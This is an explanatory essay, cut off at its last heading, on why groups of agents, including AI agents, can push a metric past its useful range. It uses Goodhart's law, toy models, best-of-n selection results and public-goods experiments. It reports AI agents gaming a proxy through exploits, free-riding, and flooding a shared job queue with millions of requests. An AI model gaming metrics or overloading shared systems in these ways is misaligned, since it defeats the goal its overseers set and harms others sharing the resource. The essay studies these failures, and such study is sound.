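# Why cooperating agents with aligned goals can overshoot a metric further than competing ones

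## What overshooting a metric means, and where the claim comes from

Overshooting a metric means raising it past the point where a higher value still serves the purpose people chose it for. A school can do this with test scores, a company with sales figures, and an artificial intelligence (AI) program by reaching a high score in a way nobody wanted. Much of the work on this problem deals with a single agent, meaning any person, organisation or program that acts to raise the metric. A less familiar claim is that agents that want the same thing and pool their effort may push a metric further past that point than rivals would, because rivals lose effort to conflict, keep their discoveries secret or leave the work to one another. In some settings, though, rivalry drives a metric further than cooperation does, so anyone who gives a group of agents a target needs to know which setting they are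 in.

### Metric, goal and valid range

An office manager wants the plant in the lobby to thrive, so she asks staff to record every cup of water they give it and thanks them when the weekly total is high. The weekly total is the metric, the measured quantity that earns the agents a reward when it rises. The plant's health is the goal, which is what the person who chose the metric wanted from it. If more water makes the plant healthier up to ten cups a week, but the roots begin to rot beyond that, then the metric's valid range is zero to ten cups. The upper end of that range is the limit, and staff who pour fifteen cups overshoot it by five.

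Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the largest errors. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the metric in a way that breaks its connection to the goal, as a teacher does by altering grades. Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with different aims, which exploits someone else's reliance on the metric. The plant illustrates extremal Goodhart, in which the metric and the goal move together at ordinary values but diverge at extreme ones.

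Extremal Goodhart has two forms. In the one Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, people learn an approximate relationship from ordinary cases that omits factors too small to notice there but very important at the extremes. Their example is a machine-learning system that fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are tiny in the available data. Anyone who then selects for high values on that curve moves into the region where the omitted terms are large. In the lobby, each cup of water might wash a little fertiliser out of the soil, a loss that nobody notices at five cups a week but outweighs the benefit at fifteen.

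The other form is a change of regime, in which the relationship between the metric and the goal differs beyond some boundary. Even a perfect account of the ordinary range then doesn't describe what happens outside it. In their simple model, the goal equals the metric plus one quantity up to a boundary *a*, and the metric plus a different quantity above it. They give the example of wind, whose speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. For the plant, the change comes when water fills the air pockets in the soil and the roots suffocate, which doesn't happen in drier soil.

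How easily the failure can be foreseen depends on which form applies. A neglected factor leaves traces inside the ordinary range, and careful measurement may find them, although a narrow range of data makes the true curve hard to recover. A change of regime may leave no trace. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, warn that a metric can show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization and then behave very differently under strong optimization. They also say that extremal Goodhart tends to appear late, after the regressional and causal kinds. A metric that has held up against noise and crude manipulation has therefore not yet been tested under the stronger optimization that a large group of capable agents would apply.

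Some metrics have no limit within reach. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that the effect of selecting for ever higher values of a metric depends on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the discrepancy between metric and goal. If extreme values are more common in the goal, so that it has the heavier tail, further selection keeps helping. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier in comparison, selection first becomes useless and then lowers the expected value of the goal. Pushing a metric very hard is therefore not harmful in itself, and the claim about cooperating agents applies only where a limit exists and the group can reach it.

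In a related result, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe, unless the reward carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent given such a reward can improve on the present state of affairs if its capabilities are sufficiently constrained, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law. The theorem is about one agent, and it applies to a group only if agents who pool their effort act like a single more capable agent, which is plausible for some groups and false for others.

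### Aligned with one another, or with the goal

In AI safety, "aligned" usually describes a system whose objectives match those of the people it serves, but in the claim about groups it describes agents whose objectives agree with one another. Five colleagues who all want the highest possible number on the watering sheet are perfectly aligned in this sense, even if none of them cares about the plant. If they cared about it and knew how much water it could take, they would stop at ten cups.

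Aligned goals here means identical objectives, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from merely symmetric ones. Two contestants who both want the same prize have symmetric objectives, but they are opponents because only one can win. Teammates who win a prize together or not at all have identical objectives, at least regarding the prize. People rarely have fully identical objectives, because even a committed teammate would like to score the winning point. Developers can much more easily give several AI agents exactly the same objective, and a person or company that deploys many agents on a single task will often do so.

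Three kinds of group follow from how the agents are paid and what they share:

- A cooperating group shares a payoff and pools effort or findings. The five colleagues receive one joint bonus for the weekly total and tell one another what raises it.
- An independent group works on the same metric without sharing payoffs or findings. Each colleague earns a reward for the cups they pour, whatever the others do, and nobody compares notes.
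- A competing group has payoffs that conflict, so that one agent gains when another loses. Only the colleague who pours the most gets the bonus.

Real groups mix these features. A sales team can share a bonus and still compete for promotion, and agents with one payoff can fail to pool anything useful. Hammond and colleagues show this failure in a simulated driving task where two language models shared the goal of clearing the road for an emergency vehicle. Models without special training failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After the researchers trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, the pair failed in 31 of 40. A cooperating group therefore needs pooling as well as a shared payoff, and predicting how far a group will push means checking for each separately.

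The same authors sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A cooperating group that overshoots a metric doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Its members have coordinated well, their goals don't conflict, and the people in charge wanted them to cooperate. Collusion is the closest match, but the authors reserve that term for settings such as markets, where people want the agents to compete.

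### Manheim's two models

The idea that agreement among agents can make matters worse comes from Manheim (2019), whose *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* extended the earlier categories from one agent to several. His first failure mode, accidental steering, occurs when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, causing a failure of the single-agent kind. He remarks that closely related goals can make such failures worse, "even if those goals are aligned". In the mechanism he describes, each agent's influence would be harmless or even useful alone, but the combined influences push the system into an extreme state or a different regime.

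He gives two toy models. In the first, which he calls group overoptimization, the relationship between metric and goal changes at a limit *a*. No single agent can move the metric as far as *a*, but their combined influence exceeds *a*.

The equation he prints for this model is imprecise. It gives each agent its own metric, although the failure depends on the agents' combined influence. Read literally, it also makes the goal drop to about zero as soon as the metric passes the limit *a*, which he does not mention in the text. The text is clear that the metric tracks the goal up to *a* and that any further increase in the metric harms the goal. In the simplest curve with that shape, the goal rises one for one with the metric up to *a* and falls one for one after it.

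In the second model, catastrophic threshold failure, each agent has its own variable to raise, and all the agents share one goal. The goal's value rises with the sum of the variables up to a threshold *T*. Above *T*, it changes sign, and every further unit lowers it. Manheim describes these agents as collaborating, but none of them can see the others' variables, so they have no obvious way to keep the total below *T*.

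In this example, the limit is 10 in both models, each agent adds 3, and the second model's constant term is zero.

| Agents acting | Combined push | Goal, group overoptimization | Goal, catastrophic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | −12 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | −15 |

The fourth agent does the same thing as the first three, but takes the group over the limit. In the gentler model, the goal falls from 9 to 8, and with five agents it ends lower than with two. In the threshold model, the group loses 21 units at once when the fourth agent is added. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each agent at full strength moves the metric by 3 and stays far inside the valid range. A trial with two or three agents would not have revealed it either.

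### What the models leave open

These models show that a group can overshoot when no member could do so alone. They do not show that cooperating groups overshoot further than competing ones, nor does Manheim claim this. His agents act "without any explicit coordination" and without prior knowledge of one another, and he says his list of failures would exclude cases where agents coordinate to manipulate a system. His collaborating agents share a goal but no information, so they fall somewhere between a cooperating group and an independent one. He runs no experiment and never compares how far cooperators and competitors overshoot.

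His three examples of the threshold model do not show a cooperating group either. In the first, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. In the second, scholars trying to outdo one another find new ways to weaken statistical standards. The third is overfishing, where he mentions in passing that the groups involved are usually selfish and that this makes the dynamics "even more extreme", which counts against the claim that cooperating agents overshoot further.

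Three questions follow. The first is whether pooling information takes a group further. In the arithmetic above, five agents reach 15 whether or not they communicate, so pooling matters only if it changes the sum. It could raise each agent's contribution, for instance if one agent finds a faster method and shares it. It could also lower the total, because agents who could see all five variables, knew the threshold and wanted the goal behind the metric would stop at three contributions. In Manheim's threshold model, the failure occurs because agents can't see the total, and sharing information would prevent it. In a group that cares only about the metric, the same sharing would help the agents push it higher.

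In another of Manheim's models, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and whatever they use up in outbidding one another is no longer available for using the resource. He treats this as waste and does not connect it with overshoot, but it could hold a competing group back. If each of the five agents lost a third of its effort to bidding, each would add 2 instead of 3, and the total would be 10, just inside the valid range. Rivalry can also increase overshoot. If the prospect of losing drove each agent to add 4, the total would be 20, and the competing group would overshoot by twice as much as the cooperating one.

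The last question is what could replace rivalry as a brake, and how much the replacement would reduce the useful work the group does below the limit. A brake is anything that reduces how far or how fast a group pushes the metric. The question arises only where rivalry does slow a group, acting as a brake that nobody designed. An organisation that replaces quarrelling agents with agents that share one objective then removes that brake along with the waste.

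## How to estimate how far and how fast a group moves a metric

A group can raise a metric by adding its members' efforts together, or by searching for a better method that everyone then uses. Twenty-five people making sales calls are adding their efforts, but if each drafts a sales script and the company adopts the best one, they are searching. Extra people help far more with the calls than with the script, so the first step in an estimate is to identify which kind of work the group does. Two simple models illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, which anyone judging a real group would have to replace with measurements.

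### Adding efforts

Suppose each of *N* agents pushes a system one unit, possibly in different directions, and the metric tracks the goal as long as the system stays within 10 units of where it started. The cosine of the angle between two pushes measures their agreement. It is 1 if the pushes are in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are in opposite directions. Let *r* be the average cosine over all pairs of agents.

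Each agent's own push contributes 1 to the squared length of the combined push, for a total of *N*. Each agent's overlap with every other agent contributes a cosine, for a total of *N*(*N* − 1)*r*. The distance is therefore √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*). If the directions vary by chance, this is the root-mean-square distance, the square root of the average squared distance over many repetitions.

Twenty-five agents with unrelated directions move the system √25 = 5 units, half the distance to the limit. At *r* = 0.2 they move it about 12 units (√145), and at *r* = 1 they move it 25. They cross the limit of 10 units once *r* exceeds 0.125, because 25 + 600 × 0.125 = 100 = 10². A cosine of 0.125 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees, so the group can reach the limit even when the agents' pushes look almost unrelated.

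| Average cosine *r* | 10 agents | 25 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.02 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.125 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 23.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

The agents' own contributions grow in proportion to *N*, but the overlaps grow roughly with its square. Slight agreement that makes little difference among ten agents can therefore dominate among fifty. Fifty agents cross the limit once *r* passes about 0.02. Manheim's agents, who all added to a single total, are the extreme case *r* = 1, where distance equals the number of agents.

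Opposing pushes cancel, but a few dissenters do little to restrain a large group that otherwise agrees. If 25 agents push one unit each, 13 up and 12 down, the system moves up one unit. With 20 pushing up and 5 down, it moves up 15 and still overshoots. Each agent who switches from up to down reduces the net movement by two units, because the group loses one upward push and the new downward push cancels another. At least eight of the 25 would have to push down to keep the group within the limit.

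Distance also includes movement that the metric doesn't register. Suppose every agent leans towards a higher metric to the same degree and otherwise pushes at random. At *r* = 0.2, the 25 agents then raise the metric by about 11.2 units and move the system about 4.5 units in unmeasured directions. This drift can put the system in an unusual state, which can break the link between metric and goal even when the metric looks moderate.

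The model holds each agent's effort at one unit, although rivalry or free-riding could change it.

### Searching together

Now suppose that, in each round, every agent proposes a random change to the group's current best version, and the group tries them all and keeps the best. Each proposal changes the metric by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 25 such draws averages 1.97, so a pool of 25 agents gains about 1.97 a round.

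A lone agent makes one proposal a round and keeps it only if it improves on the current version. Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, derive this agent's exact average gain per round, φ(δ) − δΦ⁺(δ). δ is how much worse the average proposal is than the current version, φ(δ) is the height of the standard normal curve at δ, and Φ⁺(δ) is the chance that a draw from that curve exceeds δ. When the average proposal is as good as the current version, δ is 0 and the gain is about 0.40.

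If the limit is 20, the pool reaches it in about 10 rounds and the lone agent in about 50. The pool takes less time but tries about 250 proposals, five times as many as the lone agent, because it discards 24 proposals each round even though about half of all proposals would have been improvements.

The same trade-off appears in experiments with evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a solution by random variation and selection. *Offspring Population Size Matters when Comparing Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates* (2019) reports averages over 100 runs with 5 to 3,200 proposals per round. Larger batches needed fewer rounds to find the best solution but more proposals in total.

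The waste is much smaller when the search is hard. If most proposals make things worse, a lone agent goes many rounds without an improvement, so the pool's extra proposals are no longer redundant.

| Average change from a proposal | Lone agent: gain per round | Pool of 25: gain per round | Lone agent: proposals to reach 20 | Pool: proposals to reach 20 | Pool: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.97 | 50 | 250 | 10 |
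| −1 | 0.083 | 0.97 | 240 | 520 | 21 |
| −2 | 0.0085 | 0.185 | 2,360 | 2,700 | 108 |

In the hardest of these searches, the pool is about 22 times as fast as the lone agent and uses only about 15% more proposals. An organisation that pays for each proposal would therefore have a reason to keep the group small in an easy search, but almost none in a hard one. Groups can also avoid much of the waste by changing size during the search. In *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, Lässig and Sudholt (2011) study programs that double the number of parallel searchers after a round without improvement and reduce it after a success. These programs come close to the best possible speed-up, and the upper bounds on their total work are no larger than those for a single searcher. The cost of extra work therefore can't be relied on to limit group size.

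Most of the pool's speed comes from sharing. If the same 25 agents did not share findings, each would gain an average of 0.40 a round, and even the luckiest would have gained only about 8 by the time the pool reached 20. By a rough calculation, the leader would need a little over 30 rounds to reach the limit, and the group would have made about 800 proposals by then, both more than the pool needs.

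Progress also depends on how the group shares its work. Lengler and Ravi study a search that keeps μ versions, picks one at random to modify and discards the worst. Their main result is that, for searches hard enough in relation to μ, progress per proposal falls to roughly (log μ)/μ of what a search with a single version achieves. Always building on the best version is faster, at least when everyone can measure the metric exactly. They report that with noisy measurements, keeping an intermediate number of versions worked best in experiments, but they have not yet proved this.

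Returns diminish quickly as more searchers join. The largest of *n* normal draws grows approximately like √(2 log *n*), a standard result that Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) use in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. The gain per round is 1.97 with 25 agents, 2.25 with 50, and about 3.24 with 1,000. In the adding model with full agreement, by contrast, 1,000 agents would move the system 40 times as far as 25.

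Those slow gains understate one danger of a large search, which is that it is more likely to find an exploit, a way to raise the metric without serving the goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the number of proposals and on how likely each one is to hit it. If one proposal in 1,000 is an exploit, the lone agent has about a 5% chance of finding one in its 50 proposals, while the pool has about a 22% chance in its 250, even though both have reached the same value of the metric by then.

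### Same direction, different methods

So far, the searchers' proposals have been unrelated. Agents with the same training, tools or habits tend to have the same ideas, so their proposals succeed and fail together. If every pair of proposals has a correlation of 0.5, the pool's gain falls from 1.97 to about 1.4 a round, because picking the best proposal can't improve the part of the result that all of them share. The group then needs about 14 rounds to reach 20. At a correlation of 0.9, the gain is about 0.8. At a correlation of 1, every agent proposes the same change, so 25 agents search no faster than one.

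A group therefore moves a metric faster when its agents agree on the direction but think of different methods. The five colleagues all want a higher total on the plant's watering sheet. If they all think only of pouring more at lunchtime, they have just one method to try. If one suggests a rota, another a tap nearer the lobby and a third smaller cups, they will find a way to a high total sooner. Smaller cups are also an exploit, since they raise the count without giving the plant any more water.

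A group searches fastest when its members agree completely on what to raise but have different ideas about how to raise it. Their different methods make the search more productive, and their efforts don't cancel out as they would if members had different targets. Diversity is therefore a poor guide to a group's speed unless we know whether its members differ in their targets or their methods.

Many copies of one AI model with the same instructions are likely to score high on both kinds of similarity. They should be a strong group for work that adds up, such as sending messages or placing orders, where they lose nothing by repeating a method. They should be weaker at search than you would expect from their number. The two kinds of work can also reinforce each other. For example, if the group finds a method that lets each agent push twice as hard, and all of them adopt it, the distance in the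 adding model doubles.

### When going further does harm

Both models put the limit at a fixed number, but people often don't know where the limit is, and sometimes there is no sharp limit. The tail results mentioned earlier offer another approach. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as the goal plus a gap, *M* = *G* + ξ, and study what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the options with the highest metric.

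A tail is the part of a distribution far from its average. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution, but in a heavy tail, such as that of a power law, they stay common enough that a single one can outweigh everything else. An option with an enormously high metric must have a high goal value, a large gap, or both. If extreme values are more common among gaps than among goal values, a large gap is the more likely explanation, and choosing the option mostly selects for error.

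El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the gap is independent of the goal, and they work through several cases:

- If both goal and gap are normal, the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. The correlation between metric and goal among the remaining options fades to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal has an upper bound and the gap follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises to a plateau and stays there. Further selection achieves nothing, which they call a weak Goodhart effect.
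- If the goal has an upper bound and the gap follows a power law, the goal rises, then falls, and eventually returns to the average of options picked at random. They call this a strong Goodhart effect, because pushing the metric further is harmful.
- If both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, as described earlier.

When the goal and the gap between the goal and the metric both follow power laws, and the gap has the heavier tail, harm can appear only under very strong selection. In one example, it appears only when someone keeps about the top one in four million options. The metric would seem to work in small trials and in most large ones.

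When the gap between metric and goal is heavy-tailed, a rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. That limit is roughly the top half of the options at a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% at 0.99. A pool that keeps the best of 25 proposals selects about the top 4%, which requires a correlation of about 0.9992, and few real metrics come close to that. The rule is far too strict when the gap has a thin tail, so it is mainly useful as a warning that a high correlation doesn't make it safe to push a metric hard.

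The assumption that gap and goal are independent is often wrong. When someone overwaters a plant, for example, the gap between cups poured and the plant's health grows as the plant gets worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a dependent case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the gap averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. The goal falls because the worst options have the gaps with the heaviest tails.

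*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and defines three kinds of Goodhart effect more precisely. In a benign effect, the metric becomes less and less informative among the top options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In a weak effect, the goal stays below its maximum. In a strong effect, the goal falls to its minimum, which is a stricter definition than the 2024 paper's. By these definitions, the effect is benign when the goal and the gap are both normally distributed.

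When the goal and the gap are normally distributed and correlated, the goal rises by (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) for each unit of the metric at high values, where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the gap and *c* is their covariance. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, an independent gap gives 0.8. A covariance of 0.25 lowers this to 0.71, because more of the metric's rise comes from the gap, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1.

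According to the abstract, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are thin, but this holds under the paper's condition that the goal varies more than the gap. Without that condition, the same formula can turn negative even with thin tails. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit the metric rises. This could happen with advertisements if exaggeration varied much more than product quality and the worst products had the most exaggerated claims.

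The outcome is worse in the heavy-tailed example, where the goal can't go below zero and large gaps tend to accompany small goal values. Raising the metric drives the goal towards zero, and surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the gap's tail is lighter. Doubling the metric cuts the goal to a quarter when the tail parameter is 3 and to a sixteenth when it is 5. The relationship between the gap and the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

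### From tails to a number of agents

These results apply to group size because one round of the shared search is best-of-*n* selection, in which a language model produces *n* answers and a second program, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the outcome depends almost entirely on the true quality of the top 1/*n* of answers by score. A defect confined to the top 1% rarely shows up when someone picks from five answers, but it can dominate the result when a pool picks from several hundred.

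For problems whose answers are either right or wrong, Yano and colleagues give a formula for the number of candidates at which the harm begins. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The highest score then probably belongs to a right answer when there are few candidates, but to a wrong one when there are many. If both sets of scores are normal, the crossover comes at about exp(*d*²/(2*s*²)) candidates, where *d* is the difference between the averages and *s* is the difference between the standard deviations. With *d* = 1, that is about 23 candidates for *s* = 0.4, 260 for *s* = 0.3, and 270,000 for *s* = 0.2. They present the formula as an indication of scale rather than the exact best number, and a small error in measuring the spread could change the result a thousandfold.

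The best of *n* samples improves slowly as *n* grows, which gives some protection against overshoot within a single round. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-*n* raises the reward by at most about a power of log *n* for a broad class of rewards, which includes some heavy-tailed ones but excludes power laws. The paper concludes that best-of-*n* avoids the severe failures that other ways of optimizing a reward can produce. A group that builds each round on the last round's winner exceeds the single-round bound because its gains accumulate.

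Evidence on which tails occur in practice is mixed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) sampled scores from two fairly small reward models and found them mostly consistent with thin tails, but warned that the errors were probably not independent of quality. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. One reward model chose correct programs most often when it had two to choose from, and about 6 percentage points less often when it had 32. A model from the Starling family, which Kwa and colleagues had also sampled, did worse than random choice from the start and lost about 16 points. The spread of the top scores predicted which combinations were at risk no better than chance,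 so examining the metric's distribution is a poor substitute for checking the goal.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, because people can't write down the full goal and so can't know the tail of the gap between it and the metric. Gui and colleagues show that the breaking point is easier to find for tasks with checkable answers, where people can compare score and correctness directly. Even for these tasks, they prove that results from a finite set of candidates can't rule out a downturn in a larger set. A check on 32 candidates therefore can't rule out a downturn in a pool that will work through 250 proposals.

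## How to tell whether competition would slow the group or drive it further

The estimates so far hold each agent's effort fixed, but agents who respond to rewards decide how hard to work, and rivalry can raise or lower that effort. Many of the best-known cases of overshoot come from competition, which is a serious objection to the claim that cooperating agents overshoot further. Fishing fleets empty a sea because each crew wants to catch the fish before the others do, and newspapers exaggerate their headlines because readers might otherwise click on a rival's. A single owner of the sea, or of all the newspapers, would have less reason to overfish or exaggerate.

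The claim is right about some groups and the objection about others, depending on how one agent's effort affects the other agents' payoffs. An agent that looks after only itself weighs its own gains and losses from a little more effort, while a group that maximises its members' combined payoff also counts the effects on everyone else. A cooperating group therefore pushes harder than agents who choose separately if one agent's effort helps the others, and less hard if it hurts them.

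The examples below use made-up numbers and mostly five agents. *X* is the group's total push, and the metric rises by one unit for each unit of *X*. Agents who choose separately settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain by changing its own effort alone. Agents who choose jointly pick the efforts that give the group the highest total payoff.

### When every agent gains from the total

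Five sales agents each receive a reward equal to the team's total, *X*. An agent that puts in *x* units of effort has a net payoff of *X* − *x*²/2, where *x*²/2 is the burden of its own effort. One more unit adds about *x* to that burden.

An agent choosing for itself gains 1 from each additional unit, so it stops when another unit would cost 1, at *x* = 1. Five such agents produce a total of 5. If the five choose jointly, they count each unit's reward to all of them, so each agent continues until another unit would cost 5. Each then produces 5, for a total of 25. If the limit is 10, the separate agents produce half of it and the cooperating group overshoots it by 15. In general, *n* agents produce a total of *n* separately and *n*² jointly, so it takes four cooperating agents or eleven separate ones to pass this limit.

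Free-riding slows the group in this case, because an agent that will share in the benefit anyway leaves the work to others. The joint plan would give each of the five agents 12.5 instead of 4.5. But if four follow it, the fifth can cut its effort to 1 and earn 20.5. The economist Mancur Olson set out this logic for collective action in general in 1965.

Free-riding also occurs when the five agents split *X* equally instead of each being paid the full total. Each keeps only a fifth of what it adds, and they produce 1 separately and 5 jointly. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that dividing a team's output differently can't fully solve the problem when nobody can observe individual effort. This is because a separate agent works as hard as the team would like only if it keeps the whole of each extra unit, and five agents can't all keep the whole of the same unit.

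This restraint works only while agents lose something by exerting effort. If they lost half as much for the same effort, the separate agents would each produce 2 and reach the limit of 10. If they lost even less, they would overshoot too. An AI agent may lose nothing by working longer, unless its developer charges it for computing time or trains it to stop early.

Some language models do free-ride. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game, the standard experiment on free-riding. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each agent got back about 0.23 tokens for every token it gave. Agents could also join a version of the game in which members paid to reward or punish one another. Agents running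 Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, and those running o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave 5.4. The other reasoning models gave between 9 and 13, and the other conventional models about 14 or 15. People typically start by contributing 40–60% of what they have and give less as the game goes on, according to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026).

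Those models are old now, and experiments with newer ones suggest that instructions matter a great deal. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for a similar game and then turn them into code. When the models were told to be selfish, their strategies contributed 8–14% of the time, averaged over every way the other players could behave. The rate rose to 39% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and nearly 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when they were told to act for the group.

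Other models contribute even when they can't gain from it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where six players each hold 40 units and must jointly contribute 120 over ten rounds. If they fall short, a catastrophe may destroy whatever they have kept. Four of the five models contributed even when the chance of catastrophe was zero and every contribution was a loss. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced these contributions for most of them. Several models could correctly say which strategy had the higher payoff at a given level of risk but kept contributing about the same amount.

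Payoffs therefore don't reliably predict whether free-riding will slow a group of language models. A model that does its share by default may work nearly as hard as a committed teammate, even when it would gain by slacking off. Anyone relying on free-riding to slow the group would need to observe the actual agents under the instructions they will have in use.

### When agents use up something they share

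Suppose five sales teams email the same list of customers, and each email earns less as the customers receive more of them. If the teams send *X* units of email in total, a team that sends *x* units earns *x*(24 − *X*). One more unit earns 24 − *X* but reduces the return on each of the team's existing *x* units by 1, for a net gain of 24 − *X* − *x*. A team deciding separately stops adding email when this gain reaches zero. With five identical teams, *X* = 5*x*, so *x* = 4 and the total is 20.

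A single owner of all five teams would take into account that each extra unit of email lowers the return on every unit, whichever team sends it. The gain from another unit is then 24 − 2*X*, which reaches zero at a total of 12. If customers start blocking the company's emails at 15, the competing teams overshoot by 5, while the cooperating group stays within the valid range. The teams also earn more in total under a single plan, 144 compared with 80 when they compete.

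Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed the same problem in 1838 for firms selling an identical product whose price falls as total output rises. In his model, rivals produce more than a monopolist would. With these numbers, *n* separate agents reach a total of 24*n*/(*n* + 1). Two agents already reach 16, and the total approaches 24 as more join, at which point nobody earns anything. H. Scott Gordon found this result for fisheries in 1954. When anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until competition has used up the surplus that a single owner could have preserved. More elaborate models can have a less extreme outcome. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) model several populations drawing on a common resource and find that it declines as the number of populations grows but doesn't always run out.

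AI agents have overloaded a shared system in this way. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Anthropic, which ran the test, presents it as an example of conformity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. That explanation is compatible with Cournot's, because each agent had a reason to make more requests and none was different enough to hold back. However, this is a single run without a cooperating group for comparison, and Anthropic doesn't report how many agents took part.

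Willis and colleagues mention a real case of similar pressure, in which programs that collect web pages for training language models competed to download material from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of them offline.

Competing agents sometimes preserve a shared resource because they may need it later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a language model a common energy reserve that regrows fastest when half full. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going and couldn't communicate with the others. In tests with three models, the reserve held up as long as demand didn't exceed its fastest regrowth rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs.

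The researchers also calculated what ideal decision-makers would have done. A single planner would have preserved the reserve, and so would four purely self-interested agents if they valued service in the next round 95% as much as service now. At 90%, the agents would have drained it. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could each have caused it. More reasoning greatly reduced the problem for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite but didn't help the other two models. The planner was only a calculation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether real models with a joint payoff would have done better.

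A joint payoff wouldn't help if the agents couldn't control the total. In Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game, groups of 64 Gemini strategies reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, even though every strategy was meant to serve the group. Strategies from the other two models did well at that size. The agents saw how many others had held back in the previous round but had no way to agree on a plan.

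Agreements are also fragile. In the email example, each team's share of the joint plan is 2.4 units. If four teams kept to it, the fifth would do best by sending 7.2, which would take the total to 16.8 and over the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses agents that share a daily pool of credits for an online service. It says such resources can survive with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated abuse, but warns that agents who see others taking too much may take more themselves. In Cournot's model they would take less, because less would be left worth taking. The model's total of 20 for the competing group may therefore be too low if agents react as the paper warns.

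Selfishness has opposite effects on the push in these first two cases, as another simulation by Willis and colleagues illustrates. In it, 512 users choose a model and tell it to be selfish or to serve the group, and they tend to copy users with higher payoffs. When the group size rose from 4 to 64, selfish instructions took over. Total payoffs fell from 65% to 4% of the possible range in the public-goods game, as agents contributed too little, and from 91% to 15% in the shared-resource game, as agents took too much.

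### When agents compete for a prize

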